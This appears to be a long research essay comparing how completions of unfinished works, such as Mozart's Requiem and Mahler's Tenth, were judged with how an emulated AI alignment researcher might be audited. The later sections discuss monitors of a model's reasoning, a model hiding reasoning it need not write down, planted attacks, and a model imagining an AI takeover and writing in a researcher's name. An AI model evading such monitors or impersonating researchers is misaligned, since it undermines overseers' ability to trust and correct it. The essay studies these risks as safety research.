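| Case | What survived | Type of gap | Completer's tie to the author | Main criterion | Who decided | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's Requiem | voices and bass for most movements, nothing for three | both, often impossible to tell apart | assistant | technical correctness | conductors | Mozart had sketched an "Amen" fugue |
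| Mahler's Tenth | a continuous draft | mostly unmade | none | documentary support | Alma Mahler, then conductors | a few notes were wrong |
| Beethoven's Tenth | 22 short sketches | mostly unmade | none | stylistic conformity | critics, without agreeing | nothing decisive |
| Hemingway's and Ellison's novels | overlapping drafts | mostly unmade | none; friend | structural fit | publisher; executor | what the editors had left out |
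| *The Silmarillion* | decades of conflicting drafts | both | son | consistency | the son | he had changed the plot of one chapter |
| *Capital*, volume three | a full but uneven draft | both | collaborator | documentary support | Engels, then scholars | Engels had made many unmarked changes |
| Ramanujan's mock theta functions | 17 examples, over 600 formulas | unrecorded proofs, unmade theory | none | technical correctness | mathematicians, by proof | the modern definition differs from his |
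| Dennett's answers | his books, articles and answers | none for the ten questions | team that consulted him | stylistic conformity | Dennett | experts often chose the machine's answer |

### How other scholars have compared completions

Few scholars have compared completions of different works. In *Of Realizations, Completions, Restorations and Reconstructions*, Winter wrote that he knew of no study of the ideas behind "realizations" in the arts, and that the standard music dictionary had no article on them. A 1986 symposium in Utrecht, "Fragment or Completion?", was about a single work, Mahler's Tenth.

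In *Ground Rules for the Successful Completion of a Great Work*, Carragan (2015) compares the finale of Bruckner's Ninth Symphony, which he has completed, with unfinished works by Mahler, Elgar, Schubert and others. He asks, among other things, whether the completer can tell what order the fragments go in. Mahler's draft is more or less continuous, Bruckner numbered his sheets, and Elgar mostly left no such clues. Bruckner also ruled each folded sheet for sixteen bars in advance, so the completer can tell how long most of the gaps are by counting the missing sheets. Beethoven's sketches and Ellison's drafts are more like Elgar's, so Cooper and Callahan had to choose an order, while Cooke, working from Mahler's draft, did not.

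Carragan also thinks an author's last work is harder to complete than one abandoned in mid-career. Someone finishing Schubert's Seventh Symphony can study similar pieces he wrote before and after it, but a last work would probably have contained new ideas that nobody can predict. Most of the works in the table were left unfinished at the author's death, so they may understate what completers can do. *Capital* is a partial exception, because Marx finished the first volume after drafting the third. Vollgraf and Jungnickel suggest that the third might have looked quite different if Engels had used the first as his standard.

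Ernst Krenek, who prepared two movements of Mahler's Tenth, had a simpler test. The Conversation's *Editing unfinished music by a great composer is controversial* quotes him as saying that one can honestly complete a fragment only if it "contains all of the main ideas of the unfinished work". Cooke's Mahler passes this test. Cooper's Beethoven also passes if "ideas" means only themes, but not if the word also covers what Beethoven planned to do with them. The article, whose author edited an unfinished opera by Liszt, adds that nobody should publish a freely composed movement under a dead composer's name. That rule would exclude the Sanctus in Mozart's Requiem unless Süssmayr had a sketch for it.

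### Documentary support

A draft is usually the best evidence of what an author decided, and comparing it with the completion shows what the completer invented. But drafts contain slips, such as the wrong bass note in bar 74 of Mahler's Adagio, and they can record views the author later doubted, as Heinrich thinks happened with Marx.

Empty bars are harder to interpret, because Mahler might have wanted silence or might not yet have got round to that instrument. His draft of the Adagio has almost no whole-bar rests, the signs that tell a player to stay silent for a bar, but Colin Matthews points out that Ratz's edition uses them throughout. Ratz therefore presented bars that Mahler may have left unfinished as intended silences, in an edition that was supposed to add nothing. Cooke printed only the rests that Mahler wrote.

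The lack of a sketch for the Sanctus is also only weak evidence that Mozart never made one. Levin says in his edition of the *Requiem* that Constanze and Georg Nissen, whom she later married, destroyed many of Mozart's sketches in 1799, and nobody knows whether any of those were for the Requiem.

### Technical correctness

Mistakes can help show who wrote a passage. Levin finds the same kinds of error in Süssmayr's completion of a Mozart horn concerto, which makes it more likely that the errors in the Requiem are Süssmayr's. The test misleads when critics apply a stricter standard than the author did, as Maunder did with hidden octaves.

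Authors also make mistakes, and a completer has to decide which to correct. The Adagio of Mahler's Tenth is in a key with six sharps, and Matthews notes that Mahler sometimes wrote a double-sharpened note a tone too high. Mahler knew which note he wanted, so correcting the slip is faithful. But Ramanujan presumably believed his faulty proof about powers of e, so Berndt's repair made the proof more correct but less faithful.

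### Stylistic conformity

Comparing a completion with the author's finished works is a good way to find things the author never did. Bärenreiter's *Requiem*, a leaflet about Michael Ostrzyga's completion, says Süssmayr starts the Sanctus with the choir close together in a high register. The voices have to leap there from the previous movement, which produces parallel octaves and fifths. According to the leaflet, no other church work by Mozart has a transition like it.

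A good stylistic match is much weaker evidence, as the experts on Dennett and Tolkien found. *Musica et Artes* says that Payne's completion of Elgar's Third sounds like authentic Elgar throughout, and that Cooke's is the only convincing version of Mahler's Tenth. Yet Payne could learn much less about the order of the music from Elgar's sketches than the other completers of the Tenth could from Mahler's draft.

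Authors also do things nobody would have predicted. The Adagio of Mahler's Tenth has a sudden outburst in A flat minor that leads to its famous dissonant chord. David Matthews, in *Visiting Composer David Matthews on Mahler 10*, says the sketches suggest this outburst was an afterthought, possibly added after Mahler learned of Alma's affair. If so, a completer working only from what Mahler had drafted by mid-July 1910 would have had no reason to write it, and if one had, critics would probably have called it un-Mahlerian.

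Some critics treat an unusual choice, rather than a typical one, as a sign of the author. The Benedictus of the Requiem is in B flat major, which Maunder counts against Mozart's authorship. Andrews replies in *Sanctus* (2022) that A major would have been the safe choice after a Sanctus in D, so the bolder key suggests a sketch by Mozart. He admits that the key alone is not enough. If typical and untypical features can both count in favour of the author, critics can't use style to rule anything out.

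### Structural fit

Levin argues from structure that Süssmayr can't have been the only author of the Requiem movements credited to him. Those movements are linked by theme to Mozart's fragment, but Süssmayr's own multi-movement works, like most of his contemporaries', don't share themes between movements.

This argument is better than praising the good ideas in the Requiem, because it compares them with music that Mozart had no part in. But Süssmayr had just copied out most of Mozart's fragment and was trying to match it, so he could have picked up the shared themes without a sketch.

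Structural fit can also justify incompatible repairs. Süssmayr's Osanna fugue appears first in D major and then in B flat major, and nearly everyone thinks it should return in the same key. Levin brings it back in D major. Ostrzyga thinks the B flat version is better written, so he uses it both times and moves the start of the Sanctus to D minor. He also prints an alternative in D major. Both repairs make the fugue return in the same key, but at most one uses the key Mozart would have chosen.

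Andrews argues in *Benedictus* (2022) that every edition needs a Sanctus, whether or not any of it is Mozart's, because the work needs relief from its darker texts. This is a good reason to perform Süssmayr's Sanctus, but it has no bearing on whether the movement is faithful.

### The author's working habits

A composer's habits are most useful as a criterion when they have a practical cause. Kemme, in *The Domine Jesu of Mozart's Requiem*, criticises Levin for making the clarinettists change instruments four times in quick succession around the Sanctus. Mozart always gave players time to warm up the other instrument. Levin had cited short pauses in *Così fan tutte* in his defence, but Kemme says those last about two and a half minutes.

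A composer's habits are a less specific guide to larger decisions. Carragan believes that the finale of Bruckner's Ninth must end in triumph, because all of Bruckner's other minor-key symphonies end in the major. Bruckner's doctor also recalled him saying that it would close with a hymn to God, built on the "Alleluia" of an earlier *Satz*. *Satz* can mean a theme or a whole movement, so completers disagree about which music he had in mind. Carragan is probably right about the mood of the ending, but completers can't work out the notes from Bruckner's habit of ending in the major.

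### Personal closeness

Someone who knew the author may have heard about decisions the author never wrote down. According to Kemme, Süssmayr later claimed that he had often talked with Mozart about finishing the Requiem. He had an interest in saying so, and he reported hardly anything specific that Mozart told him. Christopher Tolkien and Engels admitted that they had no instructions about how to organise the books they completed.

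Süssmayr, Christopher Tolkien and Engels also made many changes without marking them, whereas Cooke, who never met Mahler, marked his. Completers who were close to the author may feel more entitled to make changes. But these are only a few cases, and Süssmayr had a commercial reason to hide his work.

### Consistency

A contradiction is a useful sign that something has gone wrong, as the odd chord in bar 74 was. But it can usually be removed in several ways, as with the Dwarves' entry into Doriath, so consistency rarely identifies the right answer without documents. An author may also have been undecided, as Ellison apparently was about the number of parishioners, and making the text consistent hides that.

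### Openness about additions

Marking additions lets other people check a completion, though it doesn't make it more faithful. More detailed marking lets them check more. Winter cites the inscription on a painting that Titian left unfinished, which says that Palma "reverently" completed it. Viewers learn that two painters worked on it, but not who painted which part. Christopher Tolkien printed most of the drafts. But *The Creation of the Published Silmarillion* points out that he mostly did not show how he turned them into the published book, so Kane had to trace the sources himself.

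The critic Stephen Pettitt admires *Rendering*, in which the composer Luciano Berio joined Schubert's sketches for a tenth symphony with music in Berio's own modern style. Listeners can hear where Schubert's music ends and Berio's begins. But Berio was not trying to guess what Schubert would have written, so *Rendering* can't be judged by how well it does that.

A modest label can also make people underestimate the additions. Gramophone complains that some people believe Cooke added only orchestration, although parts of the draft needed more filling in than that.

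### Success with audiences

A completion's popularity doesn't track how much of the music is the original composer's. A reviewer in Gramophone's *Mahler (ed/arr Cooke) Symphony No 10 etc* noted that nobody seems to apply the arguments against Cooke's score to Mozart's Requiem, "which is much less Mozart than the Tenth is Mahler". Audiences had known Süssmayr's completion of the Requiem for over a century and a half before Cooke started work.

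Familiarity can also change what people think the author wanted. The conductor Andrew Davis told Colin Matthews that many conductors treated the Adagio as a Bruckner-style slow movement because orchestras had played it alone for so long. Matthews says that even conductors who drag its opening melody don't drag it when it returns in the Finale.

### When the criteria conflict

Correcting Süssmayr's mistakes makes the Requiem more typical of Mozart but less well supported by documents. For the Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei, Süssmayr's score is the only early source, and it may preserve some of Mozart's ideas. Levin keeps whatever agrees with Mozart's usual practice and revises the rest as lightly as he can. That should remove many of Süssmayr's mistakes, but it would also remove anything unusual he had copied from Mozart.

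Documents and style also conflict in Wheeler's version of Mahler's Tenth. *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* quotes Theodore Bloomfield, who calls this version "the least imaginative" because it is closest to the original.

Carragan's solution is to rank the criteria. The completer should first present all the surviving music in its latest form, then fill the gaps, and only then consider matters such as the mood of the ending. He compares the completer to someone doing a crossword, who can't change the clues to fit a favourite word. But he accepts that the result will not be what the composer would have written, because it combines passages from different times and the composer would have felt free to change any of them. His ranking is a good rule for reporting the evidence honestly, but a completer who wanted the best guess at the finished work would sometimes have to break it.

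### How the disputes ended

| Ending | Example | Evidence about fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| New documents decided a point | the second violins' C naturals in Mahler's Adagio | strong, but only for that point |
| The author answered | Dennett's ten answers | strong, though he later wanted to add to one |
| The completer withdrew a choice | Christopher Tolkien on Doriath | strong, because he printed the drafts |
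| Mathematicians proved a claim | Ramanujan's 17 examples | shows he was right, not how he reasoned |
| An heir permitted or forbade | Alma Mahler's ban and letter | almost none |
| Audiences mostly settled on one version | Cooke's Mahler | weak |
| Several versions remained in use | Mozart's Requiem | weak |
| Scholars are still arguing | *Capital*, volume three | strong on wording, weak on Marx's later views |

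New documents can settle a point only if the author had decided it. The clearest example comes from sculpture. In 1966 the musicologist Paul Henry Lang attacked Cooke's score by saying that no archaeologist would add an arm of his own making to a Venus, but a sixteenth-century restorer had given the ancient statue of Laocoön a new, outstretched arm. The Conversation recounts how the archaeologist Ludwig Pollak found the original arm early in the twentieth century. It was not outstretched, so people had been looking at the wrong pose for nearly four hundred years.

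The "Amen" sketch did not settle the dispute over the fugue in the same way, because Mozart may have changed his mind. Bärenreiter accepts that he might have dropped the fugue when he wrote out the full score, so Ostrzyga lets performers decide whether to include it.

More documents may still turn up. In *"Concerning the Hoard" and the Ruin of Doriath*, an online discussion, a Tolkien reader describes a manuscript about that story that apparently came up for auction at Sotheby's in 1984, seven years after *The Silmarillion* was published. The Tolkien scholars Wayne Hammond and Christina Scull presume that Tolkien kept no copy, so Christopher would not have found one in his father's papers. The reader wonders whether Christopher would have written the chapter differently if he had seen the manuscript.

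In 2009 Kemme counted at least six alternatives to Süssmayr's version of the Requiem, but most conductors still used Süssmayr's, including specialists in historical performance such as John Eliot Gardiner. Cooke's versions of Mahler's Tenth have a similar lead. Ralph Moore's *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* collects reviews of 22 recordings from 1965 to 2019, and most of the recordings use one of Cooke's versions.

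Agreement between versions on a passage is not reliable evidence that they got it right, because completers borrow from one another. Gramophone reports that Mazzetti mostly combined what he thought were the best parts of earlier versions instead of working from Mahler's sketches, so where his version agrees with Cooke's, he may have copied it.

The argument over Engels has continued for more than thirty years since the publication of Marx's manuscript. *Did Engels' editing of Capital, Volume 3 distort Marx's analysis* appeared in the March 2026 issue of the journal *Capital & Class*.

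## Judging an emulated researcher on new questions

The disputes over Mozart's Requiem and *Capital* could run for decades because not much depended on settling them, but people might act on an emulated researcher's advice within days. The most ambitious plans for emulated researchers would use them to speed up work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Proposals to imitate alignment researchers

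In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording how they respond to what they see, and training a system to respond as they would. Many copies of the system could then run at once, thinking much faster than people do. Cohen hoped the copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the idea to language models, which it treats as predictors of text. Its main example task is to "predict the results of humans doing AI safety research". It advises against asking a model to predict what an AI system would write, because that system might not be safe. It also shows that the output depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When GPT-3.5 continued a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When the title also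 named ARC, an alignment research group, its continuation claimed to present a full solution. But nobody could tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only an imitation of such a report.

*Project MIRI as a Service* imagines going further and uploading the minds of consenting researchers, starting with those at MIRI, an alignment institute.

John Wentworth's *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* gives the simplest argument that imitation is safe: "it's not going to do any worse than the researchers would have done". This holds only if the imitation is faithful. A system that merely produced excellent research might have quite different aims from the researcher's, and its research might not reveal them.

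The argument depends on the emulation being as honest and careful as the researcher, though. Such an emulation could disagree with the researcher about a theorem and still be as safe. Another could match dozens of published conclusions but lack the researcher's habit of warning people when a result is shaky. Tests mostly measure conclusions, because those are what researchers publish.

Wei Dai replied to Cohen that accurate imitation might not arrive in time. Wei Dai argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than an AI of human ability and needs more specific and expensive data, so somebody might build a dangerous AI first. Cohen answered that small or moderate errors about human values would not be disastrous, since an imitation would have to be very unlike a person to rebel against everyone. They disagree about how much fidelity is enough, and I don't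 think any of the tests described below can settle that.

Wentworth also saw that the plan is least reliable where it would be most useful. If a model is asked to write one of his posts from 2050, a post that only repeats his current views isn't useful. To write something new, the model has to go well beyond his existing work. It might then predict that an AI will have taken over by 2050, and write what that AI would write in his name. He recommends asking for posts from the near future first, and reading them before asking for later ones.

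### Whether only correctness matters

One could reply that fidelity doesn't matter if the research is right. Mathematicians can use a formula of Ramanujan's without knowing how he found it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) likewise judges AI agents by their results. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception, and public benchmarks and automated audits measured how well they did. They got no credit for working the way a particular researcher would.

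Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) supports part of this view. Much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith expects more trouble with conceptual research, because the main way to evaluate it is to think about it. The study of automated researchers likewise warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

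*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why much alignment research is hard to check. Researchers can't put a powerful AI where it could cause serious harm and see whether it does. They have to test stand-ins, such as weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. Combining results is also difficult. Ten papers might each suggest that a new model is safe, but if they all share one mistaken assumption about how models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

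Fidelity has some value when people can't check an answer, because they usually rely on the judgment of whoever gave it. A faithful emulation would deserve some of the trust the researcher had earned, though its fidelity is hardest to test on the questions where people most need to trust it. It would also tend to make the same kinds of mistakes as the researcher, which colleagues know how to look for. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make stranger mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. An emulation is also an AI system, so it could make both kinds.

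### How far alignment researchers agree

An emulation of a particular person is more useful if experts differ. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found that experts differ a great deal about which alignment research is worth doing. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with the preferences of the other pair, whom they had not talked to.

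| Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 comparisons in the final test | 77% (estimated) |
| Guessing | 50% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Researchers clearly agreed only on the judgments they felt strongly confident about after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total, and they hardly agreed on the rest. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

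In recordings of the discussions, 23 per cent of disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work. In 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. An emulation should reproduce a researcher's expectations and priorities, but it need not reproduce their misreadings. It would help to have each researcher score the same proposals again months later, because if researchers matched their own earlier scores only 80 per cent of the time, nobody could expect an emulation to do better.

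The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60 per cent of the time. When the team showed models examples of researchers' earlier preferences, the models often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. An emulation that learned a researcher's taste this way would recommend their favourite techniques even where the researcher would see that those techniques don't apply.

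### Picking a scientist's next paper

*MirrorMind* (2025) tests imitations of individual scientists with a benchmark, Sci-Twin, that covers 200 scientists from many fields, each with 30 to 60 publications. Given a scientist's recent papers, a model has to pick the scientist's next paper from ten candidates. A language model summarized all ten, so the scientist's prose style should be little help.

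The full system gives the model a memory of the scientist, made up of passages from their work, summaries of how their interests changed, and a map of their main concepts and methods.

| Underlying model | Guessing | Without the memory | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 37.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 42.1% | 52.4% |

The memory added 10 to 12 percentage points. Without it, the models were still about four times better than guessing, so at least 70 per cent of the full system's advantage over guessing did not depend on the memory. Much of that probably came from subject matter. A scientist whose last five papers are about coral reefs will often write another one about them, and a model can predict that without knowing how the scientist thinks.

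Even the extra points may come from a fuller list of the scientist's subjects rather than a better grasp of their judgment. A harder version of the test could take all nine wrong papers from close colleagues who work on the same subject. Both models are small and old, so current ones would probably score higher. But even a perfect score would only show that a system can recognise the right paper among ten, whereas Süssmayr had no list of options to choose from when he wrote the Sanctus.

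### Forecasting what a field will study

In several studies from 2026, models came up with the ideas themselves, though for a whole field rather than one person. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models access to the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers from 2026, looking separately at parts such as the problem, motivation and approach.

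The proposals matched the 2026 papers at about 18 per cent of the level at which those papers matched one another. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human authors knew what had happened in 2026. The proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and motivation than on the approach or research plan, which is the more useful finding.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, found a similar pattern even though they gave their models the research question. Their best model scored 71 for how closely its hypotheses matched later papers, 64 for its methods and 57 for its experiments.

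A vague forecast can also look like a good one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models make five forecasts about a topic and counted a forecast as successful if any paper in the next few months matched it. With the best method, at least one forecast succeeded 95 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-14B and 76 per cent of the time for GPT-4.1, but Qwen's forecasts were much broader. Among the forecasts they rated for breadth, the broadest succeeded about twice as often as the narrowest. Matches are also hard to judge, since human annotators in an earlier study agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

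Predicting someone's topic is much weaker evidence of fidelity than predicting their argument, because people who share a topic often disagree about it, as Dennett and his critics did about whether machines have beliefs. An emulation can also go wrong at any step of an argument. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of reproducing each of six steps, it would get all six right only 26 per cent of the time.

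A forecast about a field also has many more chances to succeed than an emulation, which has to match one person. In Li and colleagues' study, each forecast had an average of 313 later papers that it might match.

### An assessment procedure, with an invented example

The precedents suggest a stricter way to assess an emulated researcher. Suppose Ruth Pell, an invented alignment researcher, died in 2025. She spent her last years working on monitors, small AI models that read what a larger model writes while it reasons and raise an alarm if it seems to be planning harm. A company has an emulation of her built from her papers.

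In 2026 the company develops a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it down. The company asks the emulation whether it can release this model with monitors as the main safeguard. The emulation says yes, if the monitors watch the model's actions instead of its words and catch at least 95 per cent of planted attacks.

The company's auditors start by working out how far the question is from anything Pell left.

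| Distance from the record | Example | What the auditors can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| She published an answer | Should monitors read a model's written reasoning? | whether the emulation agrees |
| She decided but did not publish | What did she think of a colleague's draft on monitoring actions? | whether it agrees, if her comments turn up |
| A principle she stated applies to a new case | What should monitors watch if a model writes little? | a probability |
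| Nothing she left settles it | What catch rate is high enough for release? | no verdict |

The company's question combines the last two rows, so the auditors split it. They could partly automate the sorting for a large set of questions. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate from researchers' publications which combinations of ideas those researchers are positioned to produce. Artiles and colleagues note that the estimates are a lower bound, because researchers can conceive more than they publish.

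Pell's papers are also a limited record of how she worked. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* points out that public writing on alignment shows little of how research proceeds step by step. The auditors therefore ask her family for notebooks and drafts, and withhold them from the people who built the emulation.

The auditors use these papers, along with two articles published after the model's training ended, for a sealed-answer test of 40 questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research similarly, including project logs that an AI agent has to continue. The auditors also need to know that the model hasn't already seen the two articles. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* suggests giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much as possible. The auditors can compare its answer with the guesses of an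 older model that can't have seen the paper.

They also put the 40 questions to the same underlying model without Pell's writings, asking it to answer as a competent expert on monitors. This serves the same purpose as the scores without memory in Sci-Twin. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Agreement with Pell | Emulation | Same model without her writings |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, on 28 questions where she took her usual line | 27 | 23 |
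| Conclusion, on 12 questions where she departed from it | 4 | 3 |
| Main reason, on all 40 questions | 18 | 9 |

The emulation gets 31 of 40 conclusions right, but the model gets 26 even without Pell's writings. The writings help more with her reasons. They hardly help where she departed from her usual position, and she might well have departed from it when considering a new kind of model.

Next, two other teams build their own emulations of Pell without seeing the first. All three emulations recommend watching the model's actions, but their required catch rates differ, at 90, 95 and 99 per cent. The disagreement suggests that her writings don't settle the number. The agreement is weaker evidence, because the three systems learned from much of the same text, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared training data can make AI systems' errors more alike. The model without Pell's writings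 also recommends watching actions, so this may simply be what most experts would say.

The auditors then mark each step of the emulation's answer, as Cooke marked his additions to Mahler.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor needs evidence that the model can't easily hide | documented | a paper from 2023 |
| A model can hide reasoning that it doesn't have to write down | documented | notes for a talk in 2024 |
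| The monitor should therefore watch the model's actions | inferred | she made a similar change for a different kind of model |
| Catching 95 per cent of planted attacks is enough | invented | none |

The auditors should assign these labels themselves, because a language model can easily supply a plausible source for something it made up. In this case, the company's decision depends on the one step that has no support.

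Correctness should be reported separately from fidelity, since Engels mixed the two in his challenge of 1885. The company's engineers can plant attacks and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 97 per cent, they have passed the emulation's test, but that doesn't make the emulation's answer more like Pell's or show that 95 per cent was a safe threshold, since the new model might find attacks that the engineers didn't plant. Conversely, if Pell miscounted false alarms in 2023 and the emulation repeats her figure, the company should correct it and record that the correction isn't hers.

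The auditors might also ask Pell's former colleagues whether the answer sounds like her. The colleagues may have the same typicality bias as the experts on Dennett, so the auditors should test them first. For the test, the auditors should have someone rewrite every answer in the same plain prose, then mix the emulation's answers with Pell's real ones, including the 12 in which she departed from her usual position.

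If the colleagues accept nearly all of her usual answers but reject seven of those 12, their approval of the new answer would mainly show that it is typical of her. Artiles et al. say that language models also tend to fall back on familiar combinations of ideas, so the judges and the emulation may well err in the same direction. The colleagues could still catch a claim that Pell had explicitly rejected, particularly if the auditors ask for their reasons and let them answer "can't tell".

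The auditors can now report on each step. The two documented steps agree with what Pell wrote. The auditors might put the chance that she would have accepted the inferred step at 60 per cent, lower than the emulation's overall score because the question resembles those it did badly on. They should give no fidelity verdict on the 95 per cent threshold because, as far as anyone knows, Pell never chose a number. An overall fidelity score would hide that. The company can still adopt the threshold, but it shouldn't present it as Pell's advice.

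### Where the analogy with completions fails

If Pell were alive, the company could ask her. A comment on *Project MIRI as a Service* suggests comparing an emulation's answers with the researcher's own and having the researcher rate how good a substitute the emulation is. A comment on johnswentworth's post suggests that the AI could occasionally ask the real researcher questions to keep its predictions accurate.

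Even a few random checks would be useful. If one in ten of an emulation's answers were wrong, checking 30 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The researcher should answer each question before seeing the emulation's answer, because approving an answer is easier than producing it. These checks would be slow, though, for questions that each take her a month.

A living researcher also keeps learning. An emulation built from Pell's papers up to 2025 can at best predict what she would have thought then. If it goes on to learn differently from her, its views may diverge from those she would have reached.

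The auditors can rerun an emulation many times, whereas Süssmayr completed the Requiem once. They can reword the question, or rebuild the emulation without one of Pell's papers and see whether the answer changes. They can also train it only on her work up to 2022 and test it on what she wrote in 2023. No such test was possible with Süssmayr, because he couldn't unlearn what he had heard from Mozart. Getting the same answer 200 times shows that the emulation is stable, but the answer could still be wrong. Rerunning also lets the company keep asking until it gets an answer it likes, much as Werzowa chose among the Bonn system's outputs, so the auditors need a record of every run.

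People can also act on a research answer before anyone audits it. The wrong note in Mahler's Adagio could go uncorrected for decades without hurting anyone. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't count on correcting mistakes later, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The company could release its new model the same day the emulation replies, but the sealed-answer test alone might take weeks. The company should therefore wait for the audit, or at least not release anything based on a step that the auditors have marked as invented.
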